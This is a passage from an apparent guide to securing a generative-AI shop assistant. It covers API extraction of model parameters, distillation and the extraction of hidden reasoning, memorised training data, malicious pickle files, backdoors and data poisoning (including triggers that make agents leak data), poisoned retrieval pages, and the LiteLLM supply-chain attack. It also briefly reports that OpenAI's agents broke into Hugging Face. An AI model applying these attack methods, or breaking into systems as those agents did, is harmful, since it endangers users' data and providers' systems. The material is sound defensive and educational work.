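where h is the hidden vector, W the matrix and z the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. One version of the LLaMA model, for example, has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 hidden dimensions.

In a toy model with five tokens and two hidden dimensions, each token's score is its row of W multiplied by the hidden vector, so "cup" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 on the first prompt.

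| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| pan | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| lid | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| cup | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| fork | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the scores. In every row, the score for prompt 3 equals the score for prompt 2 minus the score for prompt 1. A fourth prompt's column would also be a weighted sum of the first two, because two hidden numbers determine all five of its scores. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its columns from which all the others can be built this way. This table's rank is 2, which equals the number of hidden dimensions.

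In general, if the columns of H are the hidden vectors and the columns of Q are the resulting scores, then Q = W × H. The rank of Q can't exceed the number of hidden dimensions, and with enough varied prompts it almost always reaches that number. The scores also reveal most of W. In the toy case, the first two columns of Q are W multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, so the attacker would need only that matrix to recover W.

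Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of others. The researchers instead looked for the point at which extra columns added only tiny variations. They also had to reconstruct the scores, because commercial APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens. Some APIs let customers add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used this bias to bring other tokens into the returned group a few at a time, then subtracted its effect.

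| OpenAI model | Hidden dimensions | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed all five sizes. The attack recovers only one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the others, because the earlier calculations are not simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer.

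After Carlini and colleagues warned them privately, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers compare these changes to their own suggestions, which include removing the bias setting, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with probabilities. Hiding the probabilities alone isn't enough, because the researchers' best attack without access to probabilities still worked, although it needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many.

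### Copying a model's behaviour

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. A developer chooses prompts that exercise a skill such as coding, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones, without needing the stronger model's parameters. The stronger model can also grade the student's attempts.

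Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Each account averaged roughly 670 exchanges, which wouldn't be unusual for a software developer. Repetition across accounts revealed the campaigns, which sent tens of thousands of variations on similar prompts aimed at the same narrow skills. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. It detected the campaign by one of them, MiniMax, before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

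In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Activity reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a resale service through a shell company |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million exchanges, May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May–July |
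| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | None | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations |

Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Anthropic had told US lawmakers in June about 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the later count, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice.

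Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and kept exchanges for training. The forwarded requests included companies' internal documents and working passwords.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in October, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government has rejected the wider allegations and threatened "countermeasures" if the US uses those allegations to contain Chinese development.

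The counts come from Anthropic's own logs and depend on its judgement of which exchanges were for distillation. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and cites the campaigns in support of export controls. The NSA, CISA and FBI back the general accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies. But some of the report's details are unreliable. Its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period.

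### Protecting the model's reasoning

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer, because they contain information that the answer omits. Providers therefore usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude repeat its reasoning in the visible reply. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on those that worked.

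Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited an API feature that returned a coded reference to Claude's reasoning so that a later request in the same conversation could use it. The companies saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full text of the reasoning. Anthropic has since restricted how references move between accounts and models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that API customers using Claude Fable 5.2 can no longer edit the messages, tools or system prompt around earlier reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that developers also had legitimate reasons to make such edits, and offers alternatives.

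Anthropic said in October that distillers were extracting 90–99% less reasoning than before, and OpenAI reported similar progress in November. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the average success rate of automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

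These are large improvements, but final answers are still useful training data, and a blocked company can turn to other models. Anthropic saw Zhipu give up on extracting cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and switch to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because Zhipu considered their safeguards weaker.

### Where legitimate distillation ends

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from "adversarial" distillation, which can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. Toner describes the breach in the February cases more narrowly, as a violation of the providers' terms of service.

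Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that distilling from closed APIs has always been a grey area. At the research institute Ai2, its author helped build the Olmo models, which are partly distilled from closed models. The article also points out that xAI has distilled from OpenAI. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that the US developers face widespread complaints about training on other people's work without permission.

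That history weakens the claim that training on another model's outputs is theft in itself. It doesn't excuse stealing credit cards or API keys, or secretly forwarding customers' data. It is harder to judge a paying customer who openly trains a model against the provider's terms. Using a large model's answers to train a small one to sort the shop's emails would also be distillation, so the shop should check its contract first.

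### Text memorised from training data

If a passage appears often in a model's training data, the model may memorize it word for word. An attacker who suspects this can supply the opening of a document and check whether the model reproduces the rest. To find memorized passages they don't already suspect, the attacker can collect large amounts of output and compare it with text from the web.

Chat training can hide memorised text without removing it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) by asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. It eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text, including real people's contact details. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Blocking that request doesn't remove the passages from the model, so other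 prompts may still extract them.

Later models could still reproduce long texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), asked four models to continue the opening of a book and then kept asking for more. They recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without a jailbreak. With a jailbreak, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. All four models date from the first half of 2025, so the figures don't measure today's models. A famous novel is also far easier for a model to memorise than a private email that appears online once.

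Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), found that models trained this way produced memorised text about a tenth as often. A model may still memorise a passage it saw only once, so the shop should not fine-tune a model on customers' emails. If a customer's address is in the model's parameters, an access check can't stop another customer from receiving it. The shop should keep personal data in the orders database, where the lookup tool can check who is asking.

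### What the defences cost honest users

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to honest users and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Returning fewer details | Parameter recovery, copying of reasoning | Developers lose ways to control answers; researchers can't study token probabilities or full reasoning |
| Detecting query patterns | Large distillation campaigns | The provider monitors activity across accounts and blocks some innocent requests |
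| Identity checks | Opening fake accounts | Users hand over documents, and some people can't get access |
| Rate limits | Any attack that needs many queries | Large evaluations take longer |
| Removing duplicates from training data | Extraction of memorised text | Little direct cost, though the model may quote well-known texts less accurately |

Some output details have everyday uses. For example, a bias setting can help keep the shop's overnight model to its fixed list of email categories. Providers can sometimes keep such a feature and still protect the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest adding meaningless dimensions to the final layer so that the model looks wider than it is.

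Rate limits do little against someone with thousands of accounts. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A daily limit of 500 exchanges per account would have required about 6,000 accounts, and Anthropic has seen a single resale network manage more than 20,000. The same limit would force an academic with one account to spend 20 days testing a model on 10,000 questions.

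Identity checks are also less effective than they seem. Uren describes a market in which intermediaries produce fake identity documents, or travel to low-income countries to recruit real people to complete the checks. Its customers include students, professors and hobbyists in China as well as AI companies. Stricter checks can therefore exclude honest students without stopping well-funded companies, which can pay to get around them.

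Pattern detection is better suited to large campaigns, because attackers can't easily avoid requesting a lot of similar material. Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for its extraction classifier. Even at that rate, a business sending 50,000 requests a day could have up to 50 blocked by mistake. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, to make repeated attempts expensive. Customers may therefore pay for legitimate requests that were blocked.

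A provider can also make its answers less useful for training other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how a model chooses tokens so that student models trained on its reasoning learn less. In one test described in a talk on the paper, the original model still solved 80% of the problems, but its students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. Some of the altered reasoning contained out-of-place fragments, such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money.

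Secretly degrading answers creates a serious problem for researchers. Claude Fable 5 originally gave degraded answers to suspected distillers without telling them, so a researcher flagged by mistake could have published measurements of a deliberately weakened model. After researchers objected, Anthropic announced on 11 June that flagged requests would visibly switch to Claude Opus 4.8, as WinBuzzer (2026) reports. A visible switch at least lets honest researchers discard the affected results. Three months later, the US agencies nevertheless recommended subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Their own advisory weakens the case for secrecy, because it describes distillers using quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

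The shop can take the easiest precautions itself by returning only the assistant's final answer, without token probabilities or reasoning, and by keeping the customer budgets it already uses to control costs. It should also be wary of discounted access to a model. According to Uren, resellers in the Chinese market charge as much as 70–90% below official prices, partly because they sell logs of their users' requests and answers to companies that train models. A shop that bought access from such a reseller could be handing over its customers' conversations.

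## Checking models and data before using them

The shop can keep customers' emails away from outside providers and resellers by downloading a model and running it on its own servers. The overnight email sorter is a good candidate, because choosing a category from a fixed list needs only a small model. But the shop then has to trust a file made by strangers. The file might run hostile code on the server, or it might contain a backdoored model, which misbehaves when it reads a trigger. Someone could also put false information in the help pages, which would mislead the assistant whichever model it uses. Each danger needs its own checks, because a file that runs no hostile code can still contain a backdoored model, and even a sound model will repeat false information from a help page.

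### Model files that run code

Many model files contain instructions as well as the model's numerical parameters. Developers often save models with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that Python runs to rebuild the model. Its instructions can import functions and call them with particular inputs. Ordinary files use these calls to recreate the model's structure, but a malicious file can call a function that runs system commands, so an attacker may control the server before the model processes any input.

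In 2022, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, released a safer format called Safetensors. It stores only the parameters, so loading it doesn't call functions specified in the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that about 45% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later study covers only new repositories and identified pickle files more strictly, so the real decline is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

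Converting a model to safetensors doesn't remove the original file. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), 98.7% of repositories kept their original file after using Hugging Face's conversion tool. The shop should set its software to load only the safetensors version.

PyTorch, the most common library for building models, now defaults to a restricted loader that lets pickle files call only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that this loader rejected at least one file in 219 of 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load. If the loader rejects a file, the shop should leave the restriction on and look for another model.

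### What scanners catch and miss

Most scanners read a model file without loading it and look for calls to suspicious functions. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) presents ModelShield, a tool that instead loads and runs each model, records what it does to the computer, and looks for harmful sequences, such as reading a password file and sending its contents to an outside address. Ali and Case ran it on 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and confirmed 41 as malicious. They found none among another 40,000 models from two other sites.

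The table compares ModelShield with four ordinary scanners on these 41 models and on an older test collection.

| Scanner | Found, of the 41 malicious uploads | Missed, of 84 malicious test files | False alarms, of 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 5 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 82 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 37 | 0 |

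ModelShield's perfect score in the first column is meaningless, because it found those 41 models itself. Ali and Case also ran all four ordinary scanners on 10,000 of the uploads, which provides a fairer test. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, but only eight were malicious, and ModelShield had found five of them. If ModelShield missed the same share across all the uploads, they contained about 66 malicious models, although eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

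The other 557 flags were false alarms. A large number of flagged files is therefore weak evidence of how much malware exists. For example, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, but these are scanner flags, not confirmed attacks.

False alarms are common because harmless models use some of the same functions as attackers. Qin and colleagues examined 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found all of them harmless. Most were image-recognition models whose files used a suspicious-looking function to rebuild the model. The researchers' scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each function without running the file, then asks a language model whether that use looks legitimate. It caught all 92 malicious files in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones, but the researchers assembled the benchmark themselves,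 so independent tests would be more convincing. An attacker could try prompt injection on DITTO, since its language model reads material from an untrusted file.

Running the file can also miss malicious code. Of the 37 models that ModelShield missed, 23 ran but did nothing harmful, usually because a researcher had written them to print a message. Others needed Windows or a package that the test machine lacked. A criminal could similarly evade this check with code that waits for a certain date or input. ModelShield typically takes about 12 seconds per model, so it would miss code that waits a day.

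One of the 41 uploads gave the attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. Its page described a language model whose parameters should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. The file stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times without any of Hugging Face's scanners flagging it. Anyone who had compared its size with the description would have seen that it contained no model.

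### What a hash and a signature prove

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. The shop can pin a model by recording the hash of the version it tested and refusing to load a file with a different hash. This protects the shop if an uploader offers a harmless file during testing and replaces it later. A hash published next to the download is weaker protection, because an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

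A digital signature ties the file to a publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and the shop checks the signature with the matching public key, which it should get from somewhere other than the download page. This is useful because attackers can break into a model hub. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models.

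Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signing datasets and model updates as well as models. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed that exact file. It doesn't prove that the file is safe, that the training data was clean or that the publisher checked either. Attackers can sign malware with their own key or a stolen one, and a company that fine-tunes a backdoored model may sign the result without knowing about the backdoor.

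### Backdoors in the parameters

A backdoor can be in a model's parameters, so even a correctly signed safetensors file can contain one. The trigger might be a rare phrase, a combination of ordinary words or a topic.

The most direct way to create a backdoor is to fine-tune a good model and offer the altered version for download. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters to leak data by misusing their tools when certain words appeared together. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in every configuration. With triggers of two or more words, fewer than 0.3% of ordinary requests set off the behaviour, and scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%. The shop would probably approve such a model if it ran only its usual quality tests.

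Attackers can also poison a model without direct access to it, by putting text on web pages that its developer may collect for training. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more data, would take more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

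The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much data, and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. To test this, they gave each model 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, or unpredictability, of its continuations. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

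The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest.

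Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, though further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

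### How far the 250-document result reaches

The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Anthropic warns that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research had found harder to implant. The fine-tuning experiment did involve harmful behaviour, but the researchers controlled the poisoned examples directly and didn't have to get them into a large dataset collected from the web.

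The main experiment also tested models straight after their initial training, before the further training that turns them into assistants. That later training may weaken the effect of poisoned data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes planting comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. Training the models to follow instructions left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. However, these are small models, and a general preference may fade more easily than a response to a rare trigger.

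The 2026 tests on models of up to 20 billion parameters show that an attacker can add a backdoor to larger models by fine-tuning them, but not that 250 web pages in the training data would be enough to do so. A modified model from an unknown uploader is therefore a more immediate concern for the shop than poisoned web pages in a major developer's training data.

### Looking for a backdoor

The shop has little chance of guessing the trigger. If the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and the shop wouldn't know what behaviour to look for. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a backdoor that can be detected without knowing the trigger.

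Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, looks for backdoors by having a model generate text without a prompt, since a backdoored model may have memorised the poisoned examples and repeat parts of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at the 95% confidence level. The models had at most 14 billion parameters.

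The method works less well when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the same kind of sampling to a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

Other researchers compare a fine-tuned model's parameters with those of clean models. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flagged every backdoored model in the study, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones. Those two differed only in their learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. An adjustment removed both false alarms. But someone checking a stranger's model often won't know how it was trained, so similar false alarms could easily return.

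An organization that can only send prompts to a model has fewer ways to check it for backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly fed models their own output and looked for signs of a trigger. Across six backdoored models, this method found one in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the researchers repeated the same prompt. For Llama 3.2, it found one trigger in 190 rounds on the backdoored model but reported two in 193 rounds on the clean version, so a positive result would not have shown that the model was backdoored.

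These tests used different models and backdoors, so their error rates can't show which method is best. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for fairer comparisons. The benchmark assumes that the defender has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted original and doesn't know whether the model is backdoored.

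A backdoor may be easier to notice as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes monitors of a model's internal activity that distinguished triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models. They may not work as well on a backdoor designed to evade them.

No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the shop should limit what a backdoor could do. The overnight sorter has no tools and can return only a category, so a backdoor could at worst miscategorize some emails. A downloaded model in the customer chat could do more damage, even with the checks on its tools, because customers would read whatever it wrote.

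### False facts in the help pages

An attacker can make the assistant give wrong answers by changing the pages it retrieves, without altering the model. Suppose he takes over the plugin that copies help pages into the search index. He adds a page about refunds for damaged goods, where he writes that customers must phone a certain number and pay a £15 inspection fee before the shop refunds them. When the kettle customer asks for her money back, the application retrieves the page and the assistant repeats the policy. She phones the number and gives a fraudster her card details.

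The page contains a false statement but no instructions, and the assistant is supposed to rely on help pages for facts. If the page instead contained a planted instruction to ask every customer for their card number, the defences against indirect prompt injection would apply.

| Defence | False fact: "Pay a £15 inspection fee by phone" | Planted instruction: ask customers for card numbers |
|---|---|---|
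| Training the model to ignore commands in documents | No effect | Often works |
| Classifier that looks for injections | Finds nothing to flag | May catch it |
| Limits on the assistant's tools | Don't correct the answer | Don't stop the question, but prevent misuse of tools |
| Approval of every change to a help page | Works if the reviewer knows the real policy | Works if the reviewer sees the hidden text |

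In 2024, Zou and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG*. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the search must retrieve the planted text and the model must rely on it over its existing knowledge. PoisonedRAG texts had a separate part for each requirement. In the simplest version, the first part repeated the expected question to make the text a close match, and the second part supported the false answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), five such texts per question produced the attacker's answer to more than 90% of the targeted questions.

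If the application adds the five best matches to the context and the attacker wrote all of them, the model never sees the real policy. An attacker with only one text has to explain why the other four disagree. *ToxicRAG* (2026) does this by claiming that the old answer was once correct but has since changed, and that several sources confirm the new one. A fake notice that the shop changed its refund policy last week would work the same way, making the genuine pages look out of date.

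Defenders first tried to filter out suspicious passages after retrieval. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that poisoned passages are written to be fluent, relevant and plausible, so a filter that looks only at the wording relies on something the attacker controls. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write poisoned texts that still work after an application has reordered or paraphrased them. Cordon-MAS controls how information from retrieved documents can flow through the system, much as CaMeL does for tool calls. This can limit the damage from a bad document, but someone still has to decide which sources to trust.

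The shop has an advantage over the systems in these studies because its collection is small. A service that searches the open web can't check every page, but if the shop has 200 help pages and changes three a week, a staff member can read every change. The shop can also store important policy details, such as refund deadlines, fees and phone numbers, in one approved record instead of in free text. The application's code can then insert them into replies and remove any phone number that isn't in the record.

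### The checks in order

Suppose the shop has found a small model for sorting its overnight email. It should start with the checks that take the least effort, and it shouldn't load the file until it has finished the third check.

1. Start with the source. Staff should reach the download page through a link on the publisher's own website, because anyone can upload a model under a similar name. They should check who made this particular version and whether the file's size fits its description.
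2. Record the hash of every file and verify the publisher's signature if there is one. The server should compare the hash each time it loads the model, and a new version should go through all the checks again.
3. Accept only safetensors, and reject any model that needs custom code from the repository. A scanner can still examine the other files in the download.
4. Load the model on an isolated machine with no keys, no customer data and no way to reach the internet, and log every connection it attempts. Staff should also have it sort some emails there, because 19 of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models acted only when someone used them, after loading had finished.
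5. Test its behaviour on several hundred old emails with the personal details removed and the correct categories already known. The tests should include unusual wording and other languages. They will show whether the model is good enough for the job, and might reveal a crude backdoor.
6. Trace the data. For each help page, and for any examples used in fine-tuning, the shop should know who wrote the text, where it came from and when it last changed. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the content can change after the compiler has checked it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one such collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images, for around $60. Comparing each item with a hash recorded when the compiler checked it would expose the change.
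7. Restrict who can write. The copying plugin should put new pages in a holding area, and they should enter the live index only after a second member of staff has approved them. The assistant itself should have no permission to edit the index.
8. Prepare a rollback. The shop should keep the previous model and dated copies of the index, and practise restoring both. After removing a fake page, staff also have to delete any saved answers based on it, or the assistant could go on quoting the £15 fee. If the application records which pages it used for each reply, the shop can find the customers who received the false policy and warn them before they phone the number.

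## Checking packages, plugins and connected services

Besides its model, the shop's assistant uses packages (ready-made code that developers install from public registries), plugins such as the one that copies its help pages, and outside services such as its email provider. These components can do more harm in a generative AI application than in an ordinary web shop. They often hold keys to model accounts, which thieves can resell, and they process the customers' names, addresses and complaints in the context. Some can also steer the model with a sentence of plain text that a malware scanner would not flag.

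Most of these packages come from two registries. Of the 295 security advisories that Shifat and colleagues collected, 162 concerned packages on PyPI, the main Python registry, and 96 concerned packages on npm, its JavaScript counterpart.

### How attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application send requests to many companies' models through one interface. The shop might use it to send customer chats to a large model and overnight emails to a cheaper one. The library often has access to keys for several providers, which made it a valuable target, according to researchers at the security company Sonatype in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026).

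The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically before each release. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system and took a token with wide access to its code. Aqua replaced its credentials after disclosing the incident on 1 March, but it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. The company later said the attackers could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

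Developers often use a version label to tell their build systems which Trivy code to run, but anyone with enough access can move the label to different code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers struck again on 19 March by moving 76 of the 77 labels for one Trivy component. The new code stole credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

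LiteLLM's build system did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. LiteLLM's founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the system also ran every step in one shared environment, which contained permanent keys for publishing releases. Trivy, a scanner that needed only to read code, could therefore also read the publishing keys. The attackers used those keys to upload their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, without changing the public source code.

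### What the bad versions did

LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both collected cloud keys, database passwords, server login keys and any secrets stored in the computer's settings, then sent them to the attackers. One of the receiving servers had an address similar to LiteLLM's.

According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the component that handles model requests for a whole team or company. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file that Python runs every time it starts, including when it installs a package. The code could then steal every key on a developer's computer even if the developer never used LiteLLM.

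A bug in 1.82.8 exposed the attack. Its startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the startup file again, and the copies multiplied until they overwhelmed the computer. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, investigated after this happened on his own machine and warned others. Hundreds of bots then flooded the public warning on GitHub, and the owner's account closed it as "not planned", according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A user who checked the project's page could have been misled.

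### How many organisations the March attack affected

The published figures disagree about how long the bad versions were available.

| Source | Time available | Downloads of the bad versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

FutureSearch's count works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute and PyPI's at about 780, so most of the gap between their totals comes from the different window lengths. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions a Google investigation that put the window at more than six hours. A company checking its own records should use the longest estimate, because replacing a few keys unnecessarily does much less harm than missing a theft. LiteLLM warned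 anyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00 UTC.

However, not every download means another victim. According to a comment in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?*, many services automatically copy every new PyPI package, sometimes more than once. A single company's build system can also install the same package hundreds of times a day.

Many of the people at risk had not chosen to install LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on it directly, and the version requirements of 2,054 of them (88%) allowed a compromised version. A developer who installed one of those packages that morning could also have received the malware. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

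Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to AI companies, said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, could not establish how. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains. That supports Mercor's claim that thousands of companies were affected, although a domain can appear in the archive because a supplier lost a password for it.

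Researchers blame a criminal group called TeamPCP, whose malware stole credentials from developers. Some of these developers maintained other popular tools, and the group used their credentials to poison those tools and steal more credentials (Krebs on Security, *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, 2026). Australian police charged two alleged members in August over attacks that compromised more than 1,000 organisations (Otto, *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, 2026).

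### The second compromise

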